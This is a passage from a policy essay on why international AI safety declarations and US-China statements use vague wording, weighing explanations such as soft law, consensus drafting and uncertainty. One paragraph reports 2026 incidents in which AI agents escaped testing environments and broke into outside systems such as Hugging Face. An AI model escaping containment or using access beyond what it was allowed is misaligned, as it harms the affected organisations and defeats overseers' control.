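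Participants who advised the inventing government scored only about a quarter of a point lower than those who wrote for the neutral office, a difference that could be due to chance. But the reasons they gave differed. Those writing for the neutral office tended to rely on the plain meaning of the text, while those who recommended restraint to the government wrote more about its credibility. One warned that the country might look like "selfish actors".

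The experiment does not show that vague wording works as well as general wording. Canfil's imprecise treaty contained two general provisions and two vague ones, which were included to make agreement harder. Participants still leaned the same way, which suggests that generality outweighed a similar amount of vagueness. No participant read a treaty with only vague provisions, so the claim that vagueness by itself divides readers rests on theory and earlier research.

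The setting also differed from an AI summit. The convention was binding and required a yes-or-no answer. The participants risked a prize and perhaps some professional pride, whereas a foreign ministry has more at stake. A government may also ignore its lawyers.

### Two chemical weapons treaties

Canfil finds the same pattern in history. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 takes fewer than 350 words to ban the use in war of "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases" and of "all analogous liquids, materials or devices". Its drafters seem to have given tear gas little or no thought. In March 1965 news broke that American and South Vietnamese forces had used new, much stronger kinds of tear gas in combat, and even US allies objected.

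The United States had not ratified the protocol, but President Nixon wanted to ratify it to influence talks on a new chemical weapons treaty. A 1969 review for Nixon concluded that the balance of opinion probably favoured the reading that covered tear gas. Only Australia and Portugal would openly support the opposite view. In 1975 President Ford renounced the first use of such gases in war, except in defence to save lives, and the United States joined the protocol. Canfil treats this as acceptance of the stricter reading. Ford's administration officially kept the American interpretation and presented the change as national policy, but it gave up most of what that interpretation would have allowed.

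The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 runs to about 200 pages and includes lists of chemicals identified by exact structure. Soviet scientists had secretly developed the novichok nerve agents from different ingredients, partly to get round the coming treaty. In March 2018 an attacker used novichok in England against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian double agent. The convention's members took more than two years to update the lists. Western governments proposed a description covering at least 300 billion theoretical molecules, and Russia countered with one covering seven in the same families. Two months after the update took effect in 2020, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a related agent that was still not on the lists.

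Canfil goes too far in concluding that the convention's members could not find Russia in breach. A general clause in the convention defines every toxic chemical as a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as medicine. Britain, France, Germany and the United States declared in March 2018 that any use of novichok by a member state would clearly violate the convention. The convention's lists of chemicals mainly determine what members must declare and open to inspection. This still fits the theory, because the general clause covered novichok from the start and only the exact lists needed amending.

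### General subjects and vague duties

Wording has to be general to cover unexpected developments. The governments at Bletchley used a general term, "frontier AI", for the subject of their declaration. The term covers models that nobody had built in 2023, although the word "today's" in its definition makes its boundary ambiguous.

The governments hedged their own duties. If they had replaced "as appropriate act" with a promise that each would inform the others of any severe risk it identified in a frontier model, that promise would have covered dangers nobody had imagined at the time, because it names no technique or type of harm. Governments could still argue about "severe", but one that found a model able to help kill thousands of people and kept quiet would clearly have broken the promise. The uncertainty of the technology is a reason to write promises like this one, and it does not explain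 why each government needed the freedom to do nothing.

The 2026 texts contain more commitments of the general kind. For example, the developers' promise in November to disclose known risks applies whatever those risks turn out to be.

In September, leaders suggested an international institution that could also "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed" (quoted in Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland*, 2026). The Hindustan Times pointed out that the leaders did not specify the thresholds. But leaving the thresholds to an institution that can revise them is a reasonable response to uncertainty, provided that somebody creates the institution.

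### Numbers that governments had already written

On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley Declaration, President Biden signed an executive order requiring developers to report to the federal government on any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including the results of its safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10<sup>23</sup>. These figures applied until the commerce secretary set new ones. The order set exact thresholds even though, as Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) note in *From Principles to Rules*, the reporting requirements concerned systems more advanced than any that then existed.

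President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of the new administration, which considered the order's requirements a burden on innovation. California adopted the same figure, 10<sup>26</sup> operations, in a September 2025 law that also gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident.

EU legislators settled on their own threshold, 10<sup>25</sup>, in the negotiations that ended in December 2023, a month after Bletchley. To allow for error in both directions, they let developers argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk and let the Commission designate models below it. Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the AI Act builds the uncertainty into the law rather than resolving it, because "systemic risk" remains a flexible category. The EU's rule combines a precise figure, which determines when developers must contact the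 regulator, with an open concept for cases that the figure misses.

Defenders of the uncertainty account can object that computing power is a poor measure of danger, because developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computation, so any threshold will become outdated. This is true, but a wrong threshold does little harm if governments can change it. The governments at Bletchley had already agreed to meet again in 2024, so they could have adopted a provisional threshold for reporting and reviewed it six months later.

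The better defence of vagueness is that a figure alone doesn't make a model safe, and in 2023 nobody could have written detailed safety standards with confidence. Schuett and colleagues take this view and recommend that regulators begin with high-level principles, such as a duty to make frontier systems safe and secure, because specific rules can soon become outdated and encourage box-ticking. They would add more rules as knowledge improves, and think some requirements could already be rules. But their advice depends on close oversight by regulators and third parties, and on governments urgently building the capacity to provide it.

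Other writers who defend open wording in law also assume institutions that the declarations lack. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026) argues that legal uncertainty is partly unavoidable and even useful, because companies, regulators and others work out what abstract requirements mean in practice. The AI Act gives them ways to do so, including codes of practice and "sandboxes", where companies can try out systems under a regulator's supervision. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that legal change in response to technology should be "rare, modest, and general", and that good law is law that later cases can reuse. The Bletchley Declaration gave nobody the task of applying its terms to new cases.

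### Who benefits from uncertainty

Uncertainty can also benefit particular parties. In *Regulating emerging technologies*, Gonzalez Torres (2026) studied how participants drafted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Smaller firms preferred legal certainty, whereas large and influential developers often preferred uncertainty.

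One reason was that some participants knew more than others. Gonzalez Torres adds a second, "asymmetric legal uncertainty". Even when everyone is equally ignorant about a new technology, people defer to those who seem expert, which gives the supposed experts some control over what is accepted as fact. If the law depends on those facts, the supposed experts can expect to influence what it will require of them.

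Large developers did not always want uncertainty. Meta refused to sign the finished code in July 2025, complaining that it created legal uncertainties for developers. The study also concerns companies under a binding law, so it is only loosely comparable to a summit. Still, the governments that host the leading developers are in a similar position, because they would have the best access to the models and the most credible experts in a dispute over whether it had been "appropriate" to act on a risk.

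Canfil describes a related tactic, in which governments that know where a technology is heading may propose wording that leaves out the areas where they expect to lead, as the United States did in Cold War arms talks. The wording has to be specific, because a technology missing from an exact list remains legal. A country leading in AI that wanted to escape future limits could therefore have asked for very precise wording.

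### Did the texts become more exact as governments learned more?

If uncertainty about the technology made declarations vague, their wording should have become more precise as governments learned more. In *A theory of international technology regulation*, Rabitz (2025) makes a similar prediction about legal strength. The first international responses to a new technology are usually legally weak, often declarations, recommendations or technical guidelines, and uncertainty is one of two reasons. Governments that cannot estimate their gains and losses disagree about the value of cooperation, and some use the uncertainty as an excuse for not complying with an agreement.

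The other reason is that a few countries own most of the technology. They get most of the benefits and can pass some of the risks to others, so they prefer light rules, while other countries want strict rules or a share of the benefits. Rabitz's example is synthetic biology, the engineering of organisms, in which a handful of industrialised countries and China dominate research. The United States has resisted international rules that would affect its companies' intellectual property, and governments have produced only non-binding guidelines and decisions. Rabitz expects both obstacles to shrink as knowledge and equipment spread, and mentions AI as a technology that currently faces both.

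The AI declarations did not become steadily more exact as governments learned more about the technology. By the Paris summit of February 2025, they had their full scientific report, yet they dropped the specific risks named in Seoul.

More exact wording returned in the autumn of 2026, after a series of incidents. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic and Meta revealed that their models had also broken into other organisations' systems during tests, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. In November, the signers in Paris agreed that evaluations should focus on cybersecurity, on nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical risks, and on loss of control, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para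 impulsar la seguridad* (2026). Governments also planned secure channels for whistleblowers and promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including across borders.

The incidents did remove one uncertainty by showing that agents could get past safeguards and into real systems. But governments had already named most of the listed dangers at Bletchley or in Seoul, so public alarm may explain why they were listed again in 2026 at least as well as new knowledge does. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) observed that the French presidency's communiqué gave no timetable for carrying out the commitments. Governments can say when they will open a public repository without predicting what AI will do.

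A supporter of the uncertainty account could answer that uncertainty about AI may not decrease over time. Governments in 2026 understood the models of 2023 far better than before, but each new generation may bring abilities that nobody expected. This could be true, and it would explain why governments still avoid detailed safety standards, but it would also make waiting for certainty a poor plan, because certainty might never come.

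Waiting has a drawback even if the uncertainty falls. Rabitz argues that companies, laws and habits grow up around a technology, so governments later tend to turn the early non-binding rules into binding ones without changing their content. The main example is nuclear power. Within a year of the 1986 Chernobyl accident, governments adopted conventions on notification and assistance, and in 1994 they adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety. By Rabitz's account, these mostly gave legal force to existing non-binding rules and practices, and the 1994 convention has only weak provisions on reporting and review. This is one interpretation of a single history, which Rabitz presents as an illustration of the theory. If AI follows the same course, a future treaty could make today's hedged promises binding without removing the hedges.

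## Where do the explanations predict different texts, and what do the texts show?

All five explanations can account for a phrase like "as appropriate" once it is in a declaration. But they make different predictions about which groups of governments will write vaguely and where in a text the vague wording will appear.

### What each explanation predicts

The table splits the fourth explanation in two because its two motives produce different texts. Negotiators who postpone a dispute leave the disputed point open. Governments that mainly want relief from public pressure, as the opponents of weapons bans did in the 1970s, can commit firmly to meetings and reports as long as the limits stay loose.

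| Explanation | Which texts should be more exact | Where loose wording should fall | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting interests (cheap talk) | Texts between parties who want similar things | What each signer would be willing to do on a subject that divides them | Allies who are vague about a shared worry |
| Consensus drafting | Texts with fewer parties who can object | Clauses that some participant disliked | A two-party text as loose as one with 29 parties |
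| Soft law | Texts that restrict the signers' own policies least | Duties that would tie a government's hands at home | Exact duties at home beside loose demands on others |
| Deliberate ambiguity | Texts on subjects that are already settled | Known points of dispute, which signers later read differently | Open wording where nobody disagreed |
| Relief from pressure | All texts, but only on procedure | Limits on what anyone may build or do | Early and exact limits |
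| Uncertainty about the technology | Later texts, as knowledge grows | Technical points, such as definitions and tests | Loose wording on choices that governments control |

Six AI declarations on different subjects are too few for a statistical test, but some differ in ways that help compare the explanations. Five governments signed two of them seven weeks apart.

### Paris and New Delhi

India's Ministry of External Affairs lists 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development as endorsers of the New Delhi declaration. The countries include rivals and enemies, among them the United States, China, Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel. The closest they come to a commitment on governing AI is a promise in the preamble to "work to foster shared understanding, while respecting national sovereignty". On security, they recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary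 measures". Most of the later sections introduce a platform, a playbook or a set of principles that participants may choose to use. AFP, in a report published by the Malay Mail, found no concrete commitments in the text.

Six governments and ten companies signed the Paris declaration of November 2026, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's list, and its strongest commitment comes from the companies. In the version from the Government of the Netherlands, developers "commit to implement fail-safe mechanisms to shut down model operations within their control". Even this leaves some room for interpretation, because the examples in brackets are "restrictions, pauses or shutdowns", and a company could argue that a restriction is enough.

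The wording gets looser where the signers' interests diverge. Companies that keep their models private and companies that publish them disagree about open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Mistral AI and Hugging Face, which depend on such models, signed alongside OpenAI and Anthropic. Developers therefore "acknowledge" the risk that users will remove a model's safeguards, and the importance of addressing it while preserving the benefits of open release, but they promise nothing specific about either.

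All the signers, companies included, commit to meeting national safety standards with "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation", but a few lines later the developers hedge their own promise to support such evaluation. A regulator could cite the joint promise to a reluctant company, which could cite its hedged promise in reply.

The signers recognise the value of agreeing how to classify incidents, sharing timely information about them, and "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be". Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, points out that the signers set no shared risk limits, and reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the text is too weak.

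The published copies differ by one word. In the Canadian copy, the signers urgently want results on transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch copy and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add "verification" to that list. The Canadian copy seems to have gone online about an hour before the French one, so it may be a late draft from before somebody added the word. The addition committed the signers to little, because the word does not appear in any of the commitments that follow.

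The Paris text is more exact than the New Delhi one, as three of the explanations predict. Fewer parties could object to it, its signers had more in common, and it required nothing of the American or Chinese government. But the texts also cover different subjects. The New Delhi participants were mostly discussing access to AI, and six of them might have been just as vague about that.

Where the hedges appear is more informative. Uncertainty about the technology can explain why the signers did not specify which tests to run, but not why developers need discretion over whether outsiders may run them. That discretion protects the developers' interests however much is known about testing.

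Japan's case fits the soft-law account. Libnanews reported that its prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, emphasised after the meeting that countries could take different approaches to overseeing models. Japan is a close partner of most of the signers and its leader joined the call, but it did not sign, according to the French and Canadian accounts. Its government seems to have shared the others' worries about frontier AI but wanted to choose its own rules.

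### The United States and China alone

President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and agreed on a statement plainer than almost anything in the summit declarations. They affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The Chinese foreign ministry's readout contains the same words, and Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* (2024) reprints both. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024).

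The sentence is clear about which weapons it covers, but "human control" is vaguer. It is unclear, for example, whether an officer who has two minutes to approve a computer's recommendation is in control. The leaders also affirmed a need, which is weaker than promising to meet it.

The two readouts differ on the rest of AI. The American one records agreement on addressing the risks of AI systems, improving AI safety, and developing military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". The Chinese one mentions only international cooperation and AI "for good and for all". Both governments could veto any sentence, so the number of vetoes cannot explain why one sentence was plain and identical in both readouts while the others were vague or appeared in only one.

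Shared interest explains the difference better. Neither government wants a machine to start a nuclear war, and the United States had already adopted a policy of human control on its own in 2022. Soft law explains the nuclear sentence about as well, because a government gives up no independence by promising to continue what it already does.

In September 2026, President Donald Trump and Xi also agreed in Washington on a regular dialogue about AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), by the staff of ChinaTechNews.com, quotes both governments' versions, which match almost word for word except for the name of the technology. The White House wrote of a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while China's State Council wrote "AI" in both places.

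The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reported that, according to the White House, the leaders had agreed to use the new term "super intelligence". *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), from the official Chinese news agency Xinhua, did not use it. Trump prefers the term as a name for AI in general, but many researchers reserve it for systems far more capable than people. Under that narrower meaning, the American wording would cover almost no incident that could happen today. Nothing suggests that either government intends this reading, but the difference shows how little the two sides need to settle to announce an agreement.

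The procedure was fairly firm, with the next exchange due by November, but the content was loose. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), from a Greek technology news site, noted that the White House had not said when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would tell the other. The relief-from-pressure account predicts this pattern, but a sincere first agreement might look the same, because officials often set up a channel before they write the rules for using it.

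Trump's statements about what the United States would not do were much plainer than any of the summit's promises on AI. He told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he did not want to open up American work to China because the United States was "leading by a lot", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Crawford and Sobel's model allows for this, since a reluctant speaker in it can be more exact than a willing one.

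The same summit also produced exact figures. The White House announced that China would import at least 10 million metric tons of American coal in each of the next two years, and the two sides backed lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction. The number of parties, the time available and the general state of relations were the same for coal as for AI. But both countries gain from the coal trade, and customs officers can weigh coal. Exact terms also let outsiders notice a shortfall. By November, China was buying enough soybeans to keep its promise for 2026 but had made only a small part of its other promised farm purchases, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026).

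Declarations with few parties can still be vague. In November the United States, China and Russia issued a joint "Declaration Toward Peace", which analysts called vague, according to the same article. In May, Trump and Xi had agreed to seek "strategic stability", an example of constructive ambiguity between only two parties. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* argues that the two governments define that phrase differently, and counts AI among the hardest questions they left out of the talks.

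Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and each side gave its own account of what they had agreed on AI. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The second statement is narrower than the first because it covers only "major" actions, and "major" is vague. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported the broader version.

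The Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), reports that Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control", and does not mention the military in that passage. The American government had not yet published a readout when The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* appeared. The two countries' language has therefore become less exact as they moved from nuclear weapons to military AI in general, where each has more to lose from a limit.

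### Five governments in September and November

Few of the leaders who endorsed the September 2026 Call govern a country where a company trains the most advanced models, so they could ask for strict rules with little harm to their own industries. In the version from the President of the Republic of Finland, they declare that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control" and that everyone must develop and use it in line with international law. They then make three demands, each weaker than the last, as more of the burden falls on the signers themselves.

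Companies should adopt "mandatory" testing, and governments should "further develop and coordinate" common standards. UN member states, which include all the signers' countries, should "explore creating" an institution that could, among other things, call them together when models cross certain thresholds.

Jonas Gahr Støre, the Norwegian prime minister, interpreted the last demand more strongly, comparing the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, welcomed the Call but repeated its cautious verb, the Hindustan Times reported. A signer who wanted only a forum for discussion could also defend that interpretation, but none is on record as doing so.

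Five of the six governments in the November declaration had also endorsed the Call: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. This time the companies that would have to carry out the tests also signed.

| Subject | The Call, 21 September | The Paris declaration, 9 November |
|---|---|---|
| Testing by outsiders | Evaluators should have "sufficient access to assess risks" | Developers will support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
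| Serious incidents | Governments should adopt "shared reporting" | Signers "recognize the value of strengthening existing reporting arrangements" |
| A new international arrangement | UN members should explore an institution for standards and verification | Signers see value in exploring a mechanism for sharing incident reports |
| Shutting models down | No demand | Developers commit to mechanisms for it |
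| Publishing test results | No demand | Signers agree to a standard format and a shared repository |

The word "mandatory" and the thresholds both disappeared. The uncertainty account cannot explain this, since it predicts sharper wording as knowledge about AI grows, and the looser text came seven weeks later. The number of parties cannot explain it either, because 22 leaders had endorsed the stricter wording and 16 governments and companies signed the looser one. But the text did not soften throughout, since the November signers also accepted two duties that were not in the Call.

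Between September and November, the companies joined the signers, which gave them a way to object. The wording also changed from a demand on others to a promise by the signers, and people are usually more careful with promises. The effects of these two changes are hard to separate, but under either explanation, the wording was looser when those who had to carry it out also signed it.

The smaller meeting on the second day of the Bletchley summit had the same make-up. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU and ten companies as participants, but not China. These participants also hedged their plans for testing by outsiders.

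### Bletchley phrase by phrase

The table lists phrases from *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* in order of appearance, each with the explanation that fits it best.

| Phrase | Best explanation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible" | Consensus drafting | Nobody objects to such adjectives, and they occur together twice |
| "today's most advanced models" | Uncertainty | The definition had to cover models that nobody had built |
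| "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Soft law | The warning restricts no government |
| "countries should consider the importance of" | Soft law | Each country keeps control of its regulation |
| "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks" | Soft law | Each country keeps its own legal approach |
| "identify, understand and as appropriate act" | Soft law | Each government decides whether to act |
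| "existing international fora and other relevant initiatives" | Deliberate ambiguity | China and the United States favoured different forums |
| "a broad range of partners as appropriate" | Deliberate ambiguity | The governments disagreed about whom to include |
| "other appropriate measures" | Uncertainty | The phrase leaves a list of safety measures open |
| "context-appropriate transparency" | Conflicting interests | Developers and their home governments have secrets to protect |
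| "AI safety risks of shared concern" | Conflicting interests | Joint work covers only what worries everyone |
| "appropriate evaluation metrics" | Consensus drafting | The October draft had "clear" |
| "We look forward to meeting again in 2024" | Relief from pressure | The governments set a date for a meeting but none for a limit |

Some of these judgements are close. "As appropriate act" also fits conflicting interests, because a government that would stop a dangerous model only in extreme cases has a reason to hide where its limit lies. The soft-law explanation fits slightly better because the phrase protects every signer's freedom, including that of governments with no developers and no limit to hide. Kenya, for example, had as much reason as any other country to keep control of its own decisions.

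"Other appropriate measures" is easier to justify than the other uses of "appropriate". The governments had just named safety testing and evaluations as measures developers should take, and in 2023 nobody could have listed all the others. The phrase also gives the governments no freedom, since the duty falls on companies. It does give the companies some freedom, which a government with a large AI industry might have welcomed.

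"Risks of shared concern" is one of the few phrases in which the governments acknowledged the limits of their agreement. They did not list the shared risks, but elsewhere they named cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation as areas of special concern. This focus on shared risks fits the cheap-talk model, under which we would expect governments to begin with the subjects on which their interests coincide, where they can believe one another, and leave the rest.

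The plain statement that AI could cause "catastrophic" harm fits poorly with several of the explanations. The science was less settled on this than on almost anything else in the text, so the uncertainty explanation predicts some of the loosest wording here. The wording is loose in one respect, since the governments wrote of "potential" harm and gave no probability. But they also chose a word as strong as "catastrophic" and kept it from the October draft to the final text while softening other phrases around it. The consensus explanation predicts that the word would have been removed if any government had seriously objected. Evidently none did, although some of the companies and researchers at the summit thought such fears exaggerated.

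The word probably survived because it describes the world without obliging anyone to act, so no government had to change a law or reveal what it would do in a crisis. It may also have relieved pressure on leaders by showing a worried public that they took the danger seriously. Little followed from the warning. In the declaration's next sentence, the governments called "deepening our understanding" of the risks and of ways to address them "especially urgent".

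The phrases that uncertainty explains best are about models and safety measures, while those that soft law explains best are mostly about what governments will do. The warning about catastrophe fits this division, because the governments wrote bluntly about the most uncertain question in the text and cautiously about their own decisions.

### Why larger groups blur the test

Consensus drafting and conflicting interests both predict that large groups will write loosely, and the simple model of vetoes shows why it is hard to tell them apart. When tolerances for precision are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the least tolerant of n governments is at 1/(n + 1) on average, as before. The most tolerant is at n/(n + 1), so the expected gap between them is

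n/(n + 1) − 1/(n + 1) = (n − 1)/(n + 1).

| Parties | Least tolerant government | Gap between least and most tolerant |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| 29 | 0.03 | 0.93 |
| 90 | 0.01 | 0.98 |

Adding governments to a group makes its strictest veto stricter and also widens the disagreement among its members. Both explanations therefore predict looser texts from larger groups, so New Delhi's loose text and the more exact one that six governments signed in Paris support them equally.

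Explaining vagueness by the number of vetoes and explaining it by opposed interests lead to different predictions only for unusual groups. A small group with opposed interests should write a precise text if the number of vetoes matters more, and a vague one if interests do. The 2026 agreements on AI between the United States and China were vague. A large group with similar interests should write a vague text if vetoes matter more, and a precise one if interests do. The September Call, by 22 leaders, was more precise than most earlier summit texts. Both cases suggest that interests matter more than the number of vetoes.

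The texts don't show whether interests or sovereignty better explains the vagueness, though. The United States and China have the most to lose from limits on frontier models, both as rivals and as governments that want to keep control of their own industries. The leaders behind the Call had little to lose on either count. Japan's decision not to sign in November comes closest to showing a government that shared the others' aims but still guarded its independence. However, its chief cabinet secretary also thought it was too early to choose an approach, which may have been a judgment about the technology.

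In a second version of the consensus explanation, the wording depends on the least willing government whose signature the host needs. This version is even harder to distinguish from the conflicting-interests explanation, because the least willing government is usually the one whose interests conflict most with the others'. A better test is to compare what governments say alone with what they say together. If the drafting procedure causes the vagueness, a government should be precise in its own statements and less precise in joint texts, whereas if conflicting interests cause it, the government should be vague even in its own statements to a rival.

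The evidence from 2023 and 2026 is mixed. Britain called frontier models "dangerous" in its own press release but "harmful" in the joint text, and several governments had exact thresholds in their domestic rules. But those rules applied to companies at home and were not messages to rivals. In Shenzhen, where nobody else could edit his words, Xi said only that AI should stay under human control, which is as vague as most of what governments have signed together.
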